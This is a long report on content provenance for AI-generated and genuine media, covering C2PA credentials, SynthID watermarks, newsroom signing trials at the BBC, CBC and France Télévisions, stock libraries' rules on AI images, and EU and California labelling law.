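OpenAI uses both C2PA credentials and SynthID watermarks because credentials hold more detail and a watermark can survive a screenshot or a platform that deletes metadata (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). On 19 May 2026 it announced that it had passed C2PA's conformance programme and would put SynthID in images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer service. It extended SynthID to audio in July. Google makes the same case for using both in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, where it also urges other services and device makers to consider adopting credentials.

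The argument is technically sound, but the two systems still compete for platforms' attention. A platform that only wants to label AI content needs one reliable mark, and a watermark that survives conversion is more convenient than a manifest that often doesn't. If most generators used SynthID, such a platform would have less reason to read manifests. Camera makers and newspapers would then have a harder time persuading platforms to support C2PA, because files from AI generators are now the main reason to support it.

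SynthID's weakness is that Google controls the detector, whereas anyone can write software to read a C2PA manifest. The Verge Today's *Google synthid c2pa content credentials expansion* (2026) reports that Google dropped plans for a separate public checking site, so people may have to go through products that run on Gemini, Google's AI model. OpenAI's own checker finds SynthID marks that came from OpenAI, and other companies' software has been able to use it since July. A social network could send its users' uploads to OpenAI or Google for checking, but it may not want to give a competitor that much information or control.

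Suppose a watermark raises the preserved share from 0.4 to 0.9. The product then rises from 1.2% to 2.7%. But if limited access also cuts the share that platforms read from 0.6 to 0.2, the product falls to 0.9%, and viewers are worse off than with manifests alone.

Not all other companies have accepted Google's SynthID mark. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reviewed the checkers that companies had released by the end of summer 2026. Meta uses its own mark, Content Seal, and TikTok's checker looks for content made with tools from its sister companies. In a Reuters test, Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. The EBU also saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen. A journalist with an unfamiliar picture may therefore have to try several checkers, and negative results from all of them wouldn't prove the picture is real.

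Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the partnerships as a push for "interoperable" watermarking. They do make it easier to support OpenAI's and Google's watermarks together. But a watermark isn't an open standard like C2PA if one company owns the tool that reads it, and rivals have good reason to hesitate before depending on such a watermark.

### What forced the web to adopt HTTPS

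HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, is the most encouraging precedent. Like content credentials, it relies on certificates and lists of trusted authorities, and for years most websites didn't use it. Google made it a minor factor in search ranking in August 2014, and a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in late 2015. In January 2017, Chrome began marking pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers without encryption, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. By 2020 the great majority of page loads used HTTPS.

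A few browser companies could warn nearly everyone when a website lacked encryption, without waiting for every website to agree. A site owner could remove the warning for free by encrypting the site.

The comparison with HTTPS fails mainly because a website and a browser connect directly, so the browser can check the site's certificate once it is installed. A photographer's manifest has to pass through editing software and a platform first, and the photographer can't stop Instagram from removing it.

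The warning would also be much less informative than "Not secure", which was true of every page that received it, because a missing credential may mean only that somebody resized the picture. If Chrome had warned about every image without a credential, it would have warned about more than 99% of the images in IPTC's November scan. People would soon ignore the warning or stop using Chrome.

Search ranking is a more plausible incentive, but only for some companies. News and stock-photo sites need visitors from Google and would probably pay for credentials if credentials improved their ranking. TikTok and Instagram get most of their viewing inside their own apps, so search ranking would matter less to them. Google would also have to justify demoting honest publishers for lacking an optional record, especially since publishers have to pay for C2PA certificates.

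### Checks in the browser and in search

Google is trying a softer version of what browsers did for HTTPS. In May 2026 it announced AI checks in Chrome and in several search tools, including Lens and Circle to Search (Quartz, 2026). On a computer, a Chrome user can right-click an image and ask whether AI made it. The check doesn't require the platform's cooperation, and the user can run it without saving the file and uploading it elsewhere.

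Google planned to check credentials in Gemini first and later in Search and Chrome. Checking outside the platform can work around an unwilling platform when the content has a SynthID watermark, because the watermark often survives in the copy that the platform serves. This mostly doesn't work for C2PA, because a browser can't read a manifest that the platform has already deleted.

The checks also happen only when people ask for them. Suppose half of all posts have a readable watermark and 90% of those watermarks survive. Viewers would have to check about 2.7% of the posts they see to match the 1.2% in the original example. If they checked as rarely as they act on Meta's label, they would learn the origin of about 27 posts in every million. Chrome could in principle check every image automatically, but Google would then be labelling images on other companies' platforms and would take the blame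 for every mistake.

Browser checks may be useful even if only a few determined users run them. One journalist who right-clicks a viral fake can tell thousands of people what it is, so the checks should help with prominent AI fakes made with tools from companies that use SynthID. They help much less with a genuine photograph because, after an ordinary upload, it has neither a manifest nor an AI watermark, and Chrome can't distinguish it from a fake made with a generator that leaves no mark. To prove the photograph is genuine, someone has to find the original or a stored copy of its manifest, which usually means going back to whoever published it.

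## Why news organisations sign their work

Newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies are usually the first to publish a news photograph, and they have better reasons than social networks to keep a record of where it came from. A newspaper's business depends on its credibility, so it suffers when readers doubt a genuine picture or when somebody puts its logo on a fake, whereas a social network can earn money from a post whether or not it is true.

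Publishers have reason to worry about public trust. In a 2025 Gallup poll, a record-low 28% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), who cite the poll in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, consider provenance necessary but doubt that it can settle what people believe. That seems right, since someone who dislikes a newspaper's politics probably won't change their mind because it signs its photographs.

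In April 2022, a fake video with the BBC's logo and watermark blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in Donbas. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, said "the only thing we could do was tweet denials", according to IBC, which runs a broadcasting trade show. Credentials on the BBC's real videos wouldn't have stopped the fake, because hardly anyone watching it would have expected a BBC video to have them.

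Publishers have an advantage over camera makers because they control their own pages. Suppose 30% of the views of a publisher's pictures happen on its own site, where it signs every picture and displays every credential, and a fifth of readers notice the credentials. Readers then learn the origin in 6% of all views, five times the 1.2% in the earlier example, without help from any platform. But fakes of the publisher's brand mostly spread elsewhere, so displaying credentials on its own site can support its credibility but does little against impostors.

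Some editors have stopped waiting for the platforms. Angela Pacienza, executive editor of Toronto's Globe and Mail, told an IPTC provenance summit in April 2026, "Big tech is not going to help us – we have to help ourselves."

Publishers can also use credentials without showing them to anyone. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* notes that a newsroom can more easily verify a picture that arrives with a signed time and place.

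### From the camera to the website

The most detailed public account of a newsroom's difficulties with credentials comes from Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025) describes tests at each stage of a picture's route to cbc.ca. Credentials broke at nearly every stage.

CBC first tried cameras that sign their pictures. Other software didn't always recognise the camera's certificate, and files that CBC had re-signed caused problems with the camera maker's own checker. CBC also needed a safe way to give its certificates to many photographers. A signing app for phones avoided the need for new cameras, but a picture's credentials could disappear when someone downloaded it from the system CBC uses to store and catalogue its images.

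Many pictures arrive unsigned from agencies and freelancers. CBC built a tool that lets staff sign these pictures by hand when adding them to the library. The signature records that CBC took custody of the picture, but it can't establish what happened before that. CBC also piloted another company's tool for signing inside the library. That tool left out the creation date and any disclosure of AI edits, and had problems with overwriting earlier credentials.

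Agency video is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Reuters and Sony presented a system for carrying credentials through the editing, packaging and distribution of near-live footage (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). *Ensuring Video Authenticity with C2PA on AWS* describes CBC's work with Amazon's cloud business on signing streamed video. But in July 2026, IPTC knew of no one signing live streams in regular production.

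Photoshop and Lightroom can record edits to a picture, but CBC couldn't sign the result with its own certificate. When staff used Adobe's Firefly AI on a picture from a signing camera, the checker sometimes showed "Other edits" instead of "Firefly edits". This is a serious fault for CBC because its policy is to tell the audience about generative AI edits. Video editors have less choice. Kodera (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, written for the Japanese site ITmedia, that Adobe Premiere supports credentials but specialist news-editing software doesn't.

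The publishing system and delivery network then resize the picture and may delete any remaining credentials. For its first signed images on cbc.ca, CBC got around this by putting a link in the caption or text. One link opened a checking site that loaded a signed copy from separate storage, so the reader was checking a different file from the one on the page.

### What repairs cost

Certificates cost little compared with fitting signing into a newsroom's systems. Ready-made software would help with that work, but few products are available. IPTC lists seven commercial signing products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, and knows of only one with built-in support for its recommended way of adding a publisher's identity.

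Signing by hand takes a lot of staff time. If a newsroom publishes 300 pictures a day and each takes 90 seconds to check and sign (both figures are assumptions), the work takes seven and a half hours, or roughly one person's full day. CBC uses its manual tool to learn what to automate.

It is replacing its asset library and publishing system anyway, and is writing C2PA support into the requirements. Kodera likewise lists procurement among five tasks for broadcasters, along with measuring how many credentials survive the workflow. A newsroom that has just bought a publishing system will probably pay much more for the same work, and may reasonably wait for the next replacement.

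Early adopters have also had to redo work. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum told the Toronto summit that products built on early versions of C2PA no longer work with current checkers.

Signing only at publication is cheaper because the camera, library and editing software can stay as they are. BBC R&D's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes a free "stamping" tool that media organisations are building together for this purpose. But readers then have to trust the publisher's account of everything that happened to the material before publication.

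### Proving that a publisher is real

A signature in the BBC's name helps only if a checker can tell that it belongs to the BBC. IPTC launched its Verified News Publishers List in September 2024 for this reason. According to IPTC (2024), a news outlet joined by applying for a certificate from an approved certificate authority while IPTC verified its identity. The first three members were the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Germany's WDR. IPTC has since added Deutsche Welle, RTÉ, France Télévisions and two news agencies, AFP and Norway's NTB.

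The list confirms a publisher's identity but not its editorial quality. A publisher with poor standards could qualify, and readers could easily mistake its verified name for an endorsement.

The main signature now identifies only the signing tool, so a publisher adds its name in a separate identity assertion with a second certificate. Checkers that support these assertions must recognise IPTC's list.

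Six of the eight named members are public broadcasters and two are agencies. None is a commercial newspaper, although more publishers are applying. Public broadcasters have a duty to inform people and can justify an experiment that earns no money. Cultural Policy Hub's *Content Provenance, the Media, and Democracy* (2026) reports that participants in a Canadian workshop said other newsrooms are cautious because they see no immediate financial benefit and don't yet trust the systems to be reliable.

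### The BBC's trial and its audience research

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, already recorded how it had checked photographs and videos from members of the public, for example by comparing locations and weather. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes a plug-in that turned those notes into a signed manifest. Journalists could then put the picture in an article with a drop-down list of the checks and a link to an outside site that validated the file. The BBC designed the system to add almost no work for journalists. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* calls the project a limited trial.

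The BBC chose eyewitness material partly because its research had found that people trusted it more than stock or editorial images. Adding provenance information led people to trust all three equally. In a survey of 200 people, 89% agreed that showing the information was useful, and 76% wanted a medium amount of it.

The effect on trust is less clear. Monday and Strappelli (2024), in *Does provenance build trust?*, report that 83% of 1,200 people in the audience trial trusted the media more after seeing the credentials. But the respondents were self-selected and answered only three multiple-choice questions. The BBC's quantitative research deserves more weight, and it found a mainly neutral effect with some signs of increased trust. Even so, having numbers helped the project win business approval, according to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*.

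A larger experiment produced a more positive result. For *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed mock news articles to 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Each person rated one brand with high public trust and one with low trust, such as BBC News and The Sun. The table shows how much each label raised trust in the brand on a seven-point scale. The average without a label was about 3.9.

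| Information under the picture | Gain in trust |
|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo | 0.13 |
| Logo, with source, date and place | 0.29 |
| All of these, with verification checks and edits | 0.50 |

The logo alone made no difference in the US. Low-trust brands gained slightly more than high-trust ones. With the fullest label, the difference was about 0.16 points, which would close about 15% of the 1.05-point gap between them. The public broadcasters on IPTC's list may therefore have less to gain than the tabloids that aren't on it.

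The experiment probably overstates what a real site would achieve. The details appeared directly under each picture, so nobody had to click to see them, and the researchers made up some of the information when they couldn't find the original. They also didn't test the same details in an ordinary caption. Readers may have responded to the date and place rather than to the fact that the information came from a signed record. If so, a publisher could get much of the benefit on its own site by writing better captions.

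### Who signs routinely

France Télévisions has gone further than the BBC towards routine use. From October 2024 to January 2025, its engineers worked with Dalet, its news production software supplier, to automate the signing of the 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. bulletins, which come to about 730 videos a year. It now publishes the latest signed bulletins on a dedicated page of its franceinfo site, according to Jouinot (2025), in *France Télévisions adopts the C2PA standard to authenticate its content*.

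Each bulletin is a single video file, which makes signing simple. But people tend to share news on social media as clips, and a clip cut with ordinary software won't have a valid credential.

AFP's use of credentials is harder to judge. The agency is on the publisher list, and IPTC displays a signed test image from it, but neither fact shows that AFP signs the pictures it sends to customers every day. If AFP did sign them, one company would be supplying many newsrooms with pictures that carry credentials.

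Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has a more urgent reason to sign. Kodera uses Ukraine as the leading example in an account of the Media Provenance Summit, which the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union hosted in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. Kodera argues that AI fakes have become so convincing that the task is now to sign what is genuine, rather than to expose fakes, as people once hoped credentials would.

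Suspilne had announced its decision to do this in July. It began with a beta credential display for photographs and plans to add audio and video later. Suspilne says the system should let people quickly distinguish its original content from synthetic material, though for now that can apply only to the photographs it signs.

The project depended heavily on outside help. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two signing cameras and for services to transfer the pictures securely. The certificate authority SSL.com provided certificates for free. The UK's Foreign Office supported the funding, according to CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026). Two cameras can cover only part of the war, so most of Suspilne's pictures will presumably still come from cameras that don't sign.

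The UK government is testing credentials on its own material for much the same reason. In *Content Credentials: how we're helping you spot trusted government content* (6 October 2026), the Government Communications service announced a trial lasting a few weeks on some of its digital content. It wants the public, journalists and fact-checkers to be able to use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to confirm that content came from an official channel.

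This will help a journalist who has the original file more than someone who sees a copy on social media. The government also says people can check that nobody has changed its content "in a misleading way", but a credential can't show whether a change is misleading.

| Organisation | What it signs | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Télévisions | Two daily news bulletins | Routine | About 730 videos a year |
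| BBC Verify | Checked eyewitness pictures and video | Limited trial | Selected articles, no total given |
| CBC/Radio-Canada | Selected pictures, by hand | Trial | First images by September 2025, no total given |
| AFP | Photographs | Routine use not established | One public test image |
| Suspilne | Original photographs | Beta | Two donated cameras, no total given |
| UK government | Some digital content | Trial | No total given |

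Norway has the most ambitious plan. Project Reynir, led by the industry group Media Cluster Norway, aimed to have 80% of the country's newsrooms using C2PA by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, NTB is the only Norwegian organisation that IPTC names in its account of the list. Newsrooms can use C2PA without joining the list, but the project looks unlikely to reach 80%.

### Objections to signing the news

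Signing can endanger sources and photographers, because C2PA makes details such as time and place easy for any compatible system to read and exchange, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains. Until more tools can redact manifests properly, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher deletes every earlier manifest and adds a new one with only the information it is willing to vouch for. A source can then prove their identity to the newsroom and stay anonymous to everyone else.

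This works well for the published file, but it doesn't protect a photographer if soldiers seize the camera at a checkpoint, or a source if the original file leaks from the newsroom. It also removes the camera's signature from the public copy, so expensive signing cameras would mainly help the newsroom with its own checks.

Another worry is that credentials will make small publishers and ordinary witnesses look less trustworthy. The Canadian workshop warned that local news could become "invisible or overlooked" if it lacked recognised credentials. Supporters reply that shared tools and grants can lower the cost, and Project Reynir set out to give Norway's 200 or so local newspapers the same technology as large newsrooms. But even Suspilne, a national broadcaster, needed donated equipment, so a small newsroom without a sponsor may struggle. The workshop proposed grants for upgrades, but it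 also suggested denying grants to organisations that don't comply.

The BBC's approach works better for witnesses, because they can film an event on any phone and BBC Verify can then check the video and sign it. This only helps when a newsroom has the time and interest to check, so a lot of genuine footage will go unsigned.

Finally, readers may not care about credentials, even on sites that display them. The BBC's survey found plenty of interest, but respondents were answering questions about provenance rather than reading the news. As with browser checks, a few users may be enough if they include journalists and fact-checkers. That is a reasonable case for signing files, but a weaker one for building elaborate displays. The BBC could help settle the matter by releasing the share of readers who opened the credentials in its trial, which its published results omit.

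## How stock-media companies use provenance

About half of the customers who buy news pictures from Getty Images or Shutterstock, two of the largest picture libraries, also buy stock images from them. This figure comes from *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), a review of the companies' planned merger by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator. Stock images are ready-made photographs, illustrations and videos that a library licenses to many customers, mostly for advertising. A library has a more direct reason than a newspaper to care where a picture came from, because it sells the right to use the picture and often promises to pay if that right turns out to be faulty.

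### What buyers pay for

An advertiser that wants to use a picture of a stranger needs permission from the copyright owner and from the stranger, who gives it by signing a model release. In its April 2026 licence, Getty Images warrants that normal use of nearly all its pictures won't infringe the creator's copyright. For stock images that customers pay for once and can reuse, it also warrants that normal use won't infringe trademarks or violate anyone's privacy. If one of these promises is false, Getty covers the customer's damages and legal costs, a commitment called an indemnity.

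The amount of liability a stock-media company accepts varies with the price of the product. The CMA notes that Getty's main brand has no cap, while iStock, its cheaper brand, limits its liability to $10,000 per item under a standard licence and $20,000 under an extended one. A customer facing a $150,000 claim over a picture under the standard iStock licence would have to pay the remaining $140,000.

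A stock-media library needs to avoid customers' claims over bad pictures. If it earns $10 from a download and a bad picture leads to a $50,000 claim (both figures are invented), that claim equals the income from 5,000 downloads. A social network has no customer to compensate when a post turns out to be fake, because nobody buys individual posts.

However, Getty's indemnity covers rights claims, and the company doesn't warrant the accuracy of its captions or metadata. Suppose a travel firm licenses what looks like a photograph of a Norwegian fjord and then learns that AI made it. If the picture infringes nobody's rights, the firm seems to have no claim under Getty's warranties, even if it has to withdraw an advertisement. A wrong statement of origin costs Getty money mainly when it hides a rights problem, for example when the contributor stole the picture.

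Getty gives the same indemnity for images from its own generator, unless the customer's prompt or reference image caused the claim. The legal risk therefore comes more from not knowing which model made a picture and what went into it than from the use of AI.

### Four libraries' rules on AI images

Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for refusing AI images from contributors. The company holds that no individual can own such an image, and it can't verify which model made most of them, so it can't ensure that the artists whose work trained the model get paid. Pond5, a video library that Shutterstock owns, refuses them for similar reasons. A content credential from OpenAI or Google could show which model made an image, but Shutterstock would presumably still refuse it, because the credential wouldn't settle who owns the image or get any artists paid.

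Despite the ban, Shutterstock's library includes AI images that customers made with the company's own generator, and other customers can license them.

| Library | AI images from contributors | The company's own generator | How buyers can recognise AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images | Banned as of 2023 | Sold with an indemnity | Editorial credit must name "Getty Images AI Generator" |
| Shutterstock | Refused | Output joins the library | AI label, as of 2023 |
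| Adobe Stock | Accepted if declared | Firefly, also sold separately | AI label, search filter, and a credential on download (announced in 2023) |
| Pond5 | Refused | Left to Shutterstock | Relies on the ban |

Adobe Stock is the only library with a usable count of AI images. Robert Kneschke, a photographer who has tracked the library since 2023, found 313 million AI images and 342 million other works in April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). AI images made up 48% of the total, up from 2.5% two years earlier. Adobe disputed the percentage but gave no other figure in its statement to PetaPixel.

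In October 2025, a user of Adobe's forum also put the share of AI images at about 48%, in the thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025). The user counted more than 434 million works outside the AI category, which at that share would mean about 400 million AI images. Both counts probably depend on Adobe's own labels, in which case they miss any AI image whose contributor didn't declare it.

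### From upload to download at Adobe Stock

Adobe publishes the most detail about how pictures enter its library. A contributor signs in to an account and, by submitting a file, warrants to Adobe that they hold the necessary rights. Because submissions are tied to an account, Adobe can punish a contributor by removing their pictures or closing the account.

At upload, Adobe uses credentials only to exclude work whose creators have recorded that they don't want AI models trained on it. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*, creators can't upload such work to Adobe Stock because Adobe uses the library to train Firefly. A photographer with such a credential is therefore worse off at upload than one without any, though exporting a copy without the manifest would presumably get round the restriction.

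Contributors to Adobe's stock library tick a box if a file was "Created using generative AI tools", and another if the people and property in it are fictional. An AI image based on a real person needs a model release. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, last updated in June 2026, contributors must declare AI editing if it adds or changes the main subject, but not if it only extends the background. C2PA's source type has a value for photographs that AI has partly filled in, so a photograph with an AI-extended background could carry an AI mark in its credential and still appear in Adobe's non-AI results, while complying with both sets of rules.

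Software and people then review the submission. By Kneschke's count, Adobe was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take about 340 people working eight hours every day, not counting the time needed for photographs. Contributors sometimes waited more than two months, and in May 2025 Adobe limited uploads based partly on contributors' past acceptance rates and sales.

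Stock-image prices don't leave much money for checking images. Thubron reported in *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock* that contributors received 33% of each sale, or between 33 cents and $26.40. Adobe kept 67 cents from the cheapest sale.

The contributor also supplies a title and keywords. Adobe used to require the words "generative AI" there, but in June 2023 an Adobe employee told contributors they could leave them out because the site now had an AI label and a search filter (Hayward, 2023). This made the checkbox more important. The filter lets customers exclude AI images from a search, but only those that contributors have declared or reviewers have caught.

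Đuđić reports in *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events* that Adobe planned in November 2023 to attach a credential to every AI image at the last step, the download. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* now lists Adobe Stock among the products that offer credentials. If the credential's statement that an image is AI-generated comes from the contributor's checkbox, Adobe's signature shows only that Adobe recorded a declaration, and an undeclared AI image would be downloaded without that statement.

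A library can also lose a photograph's original credential before the sale. Getty prices many pictures by file size, and if it made smaller versions of a signed photograph, it would have to re-sign each one for the hard binding to match. At Shutterstock, photographers can't easily add a watermark as a backup soft binding, because the company tells contributors not to embed their own. The rule is probably meant for visible watermarks, but as written it also covers hidden ones.

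Getty's customers must keep any metadata embedded in the files they buy. This requirement is in a clause on electronic storage, so it clearly applies to the copy on a customer's server but less clearly to a resized copy on a website. Few published pictures have a C2PA manifest to keep. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 0.09% of sampled images had one on 19 May 2026 and 0.22% had one on 1 July.

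### The war images of 2023

Adobe Stock began accepting AI images in late 2022. About a year later, during the Israel–Hamas war, the Australian news site Crikey searched it for "Palestine". The first result was a realistic picture of a missile attack on a city, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI". A handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters had published the picture without disclosing that AI had made it, and Crikey couldn't establish whether they knew it was AI-generated.

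According to The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They’re AI fakes* (2023), a stock-image search for "Gaza" returned about 13,000 results, of which more than 3,000 had an AI label. Several of the top results, including pictures of frightened children fleeing a ruined neighbourhood, looked AI-made but had no label. A search for "Ukraine war" found over 15,000 fakes. The Post saw no sign that any of these images had gone viral or misled large numbers of people.

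The contributor declared that the missile picture was AI-generated. Adobe labelled it, and its title contained the words "generative AI". Reviewers had no reason to reject it, because Adobe didn't yet prohibit AI pictures of real wars. But Adobe's label stayed on its website when publishers downloaded the picture, and they didn't add their own. YouTube's notice was lost in much the same way when someone copied the fake nuclear blast to TikTok. For the pictures of children, the declaration apparently failed and review didn't catch it.

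Adobe first replied that it had labelling policies and meant the images as conceptual illustrations. It then banned AI images whose titles implied a real news event, prohibited misleading editorial use, promised clearer labels, and planned to attach the credentials to downloads. Hayward (2023) told contributors about the ban on 22 November in *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines*. The day after Adobe announced the changes, the Post still found thousands of AI images of news events on the site.

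Adobe's title rule is the easiest to enforce, but a contributor could keep selling the missile picture by retitling it "burning city". Adobe has since extended the rule to keywords and prompts. It usually can't see prompts typed into another company's generator, although a credential could record them.

The credential plan addressed the actual failure better, since it put the AI disclosure inside the file. But it might not have changed much in this case, because the publishers had already ignored the title and most websites would have deleted the manifest before a reader could check it.

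By September 2024, Adobe had tripled its moderation team and reclassified or removed over 100,000 items (Adobe, 2024). By Kneschke's figures, the library already held some 340 million works in May 2023, so these items were about 0.03% of it. Later customer complaints suggest that Adobe missed most of the mislabelled images, though the low share could also mean that there were few to find.

### Why the libraries want to know

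Getty has the clearest commercial reason to keep AI images separate from photographs. In *Getty Images' Answer to AI Slop*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, the company offers political campaigns "authentic, verified" content and says it establishes provenance through automated and human checks. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, criticised Adobe in 2023 for relying on contributors to label their own work. Peters was right that this is a weakness, but Getty also benefits when customers distrust Adobe Stock.

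That selling point matters more as AI images improve. In October 2025, the CMA thought AI generators were unlikely to replace stock images for many customers within a few years, partly because of concerns about authenticity and licensing (Capital Brief, *UK competition watchdog raises concerns over Getty Images Shutterstock merger*). By May 2026, it expected competition from AI to increase substantially. Getty and Shutterstock's merger has since collapsed, so they face that competition separately. One customer who cancelled a trial of Adobe Stock complained that they could make AI images themselves without paying $30 a month.

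Provenance matters less to customers choosing a library than the range of images, how well the library suits their needs, and quality, which they mentioned most often in the CMA's survey. They may take the legal protection for granted until they need it.

Libraries also license their collections to AI companies as training data, so they need to know who owns each picture. Getty forbids ordinary customers to train AI on its images or captions without permission. In its training disclosure under EU law, Getty reports that its own generator was trained on 479 million fully licensed images from Getty and the data partners of Bria, an AI company. Contributor agreements can support that claim for old photographs that never had a credential. Adobe's 2024 bonus for contributors whose work trained Firefly also covered AI images, which suggests that training data doesn't have to be made by people.

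Customers increasingly need to know whether stock media is AI-generated. In *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, Al Yonder (2025) describes working on a documentary series that couldn't use AI images. Of ten preview clips from Adobe Stock, at least three were AI-made, and they nearly went into the finished programmes. In February 2026, another customer in the same discussion said they had to tell the public when an image was AI-generated but often had to guess. These forum complaints don't give an error rate, but they show how a missing declaration passes the risk to the customer.

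Getty has signed both sections of the EU's code on marking and labelling AI content, one for companies that provide generators and one for organisations that use them. Neither Adobe nor Shutterstock was on the European Commission (2026) list of signatories on 18 November. Signing the code doesn't oblige Getty to put credentials on photographs, the pictures it most wants customers to trust.

### Contracts and credentials

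For now, stock-media companies rely much more on contributor contracts than on credentials. Adobe Stock's AI label and search filter depend on a checkbox, so they could keep working without credentials. Without contributor contracts, a library would have no licences to sell and could hardly afford to offer an indemnity. Neither Adobe in its AI guidelines nor Shutterstock in its AI policy asks contributors for a credential.

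But contracts with contributors can be hard to enforce. A contributor who made 33 cents from a stolen picture probably can't repay a $50,000 claim, and someone whose account Adobe closes may be able to open another. Contracts also don't help readers, who never see them. Readers of the sites that published the missile picture had no agreement with Adobe and no label to check.

Al Yonder wanted Adobe to require proof of authenticity before selling anything as free of AI. A strict rule would exclude most older photographs and the work of anyone without a camera that signs its images. Adobe could instead add an optional search category for pictures with a trusted camera credential. An experienced member of Adobe's forum says Adobe's reviewers sometimes reject genuine work as AI-made, so the photographers affected would have a good reason to use the category.

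## Legal duties in the European Union and California

From 1 January 2027, California will require large social networks to check the posts they distribute for standard provenance data, show that data to users and not knowingly remove it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide AI generators and on organisations that use them, so a platform that only hosts other people's posts has no direct duty under it.

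| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Generators | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals using AI | Label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce risks to society | Already applies | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
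| California SB 942, amended by SB 1000 | Generators | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 (amended 30 September) | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| California AB 853, amended by AB 2713 | Large platforms | Detect, show and not knowingly strip provenance data | 1 January 2027 | Same |
| California AB 853 | Camera and phone makers | Add a hidden disclosure by default | 1 January 2028 | Same |

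### Generators and deployers under the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", the organisations or professionals that use an AI system, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. An AI-generated cartoon dragon therefore needs a machine-readable mark but no visible label.

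Suppose an advertising agency generates a video of a celebrity praising a soft drink and posts it on Instagram for a client. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the company that provides the generator has to mark the video, and the agency has to label it. The client has no duty if it let the agency decide whether and how to use AI. Neither does Instagram, because it only distributes a video somebody else made. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means, but regulators will presumably follow them.

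If a teenager makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media, nobody has to label it, because the EU AI Act exempts purely personal use. The Act then requires only the hidden mark that the AI generator adds, and Instagram can delete that mark without breaking the Act. The European Commission says platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but a platform that ignores this advice faces no fine under Article 50.

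The exemption doesn't cover people who regularly earn money from the activity. People who post AI videos in bulk on TikTok for income would therefore have to label their deepfakes, although a regulator would have to find out who runs each account before enforcing this.

Generators don't have to mark output when they only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. No one has to mark material made before 2 August 2026, so the hundreds of millions of AI images that Adobe Stock held before that date can stay as they are.

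Generators that were on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking. Meta's Muse Image, for example, came out on 7 July, so it got the extra four months. Deployers got no extra time, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. An agency could therefore have had to label a deepfake during the autumn even though the generator that made it didn't yet have to mark it.

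The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion and its maximum fine about $6.8 billion. Regulators must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate, so a first fine would probably be far smaller.

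National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises generators that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, which should include Google's and OpenAI's. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain. The grace period ended only three days ago, so it is too early to judge how strictly the national authorities or the AI Office will enforce the article.

### What EU law asks of platforms

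Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to most large platform companies because they have their own AI generators. Google has to mark images made by Gemini, and Meta has to mark those made by Meta AI. The duty doesn't cover files that users upload from elsewhere, and unlike the rules in China and India, Article 50 doesn't require platforms to check uploads.

The EU rules on visible labels could affect platforms more than they seem to. A label must be clear by the time a person first sees the content, and the European Commission says that information hidden under layers of menu options, for example, doesn't qualify. Meta sometimes puts its label for AI-made ads in the three-dot menu. An advertiser that relied on a label there to disclose a deepfake would probably be breaking the law, even though Meta chose where to put it.

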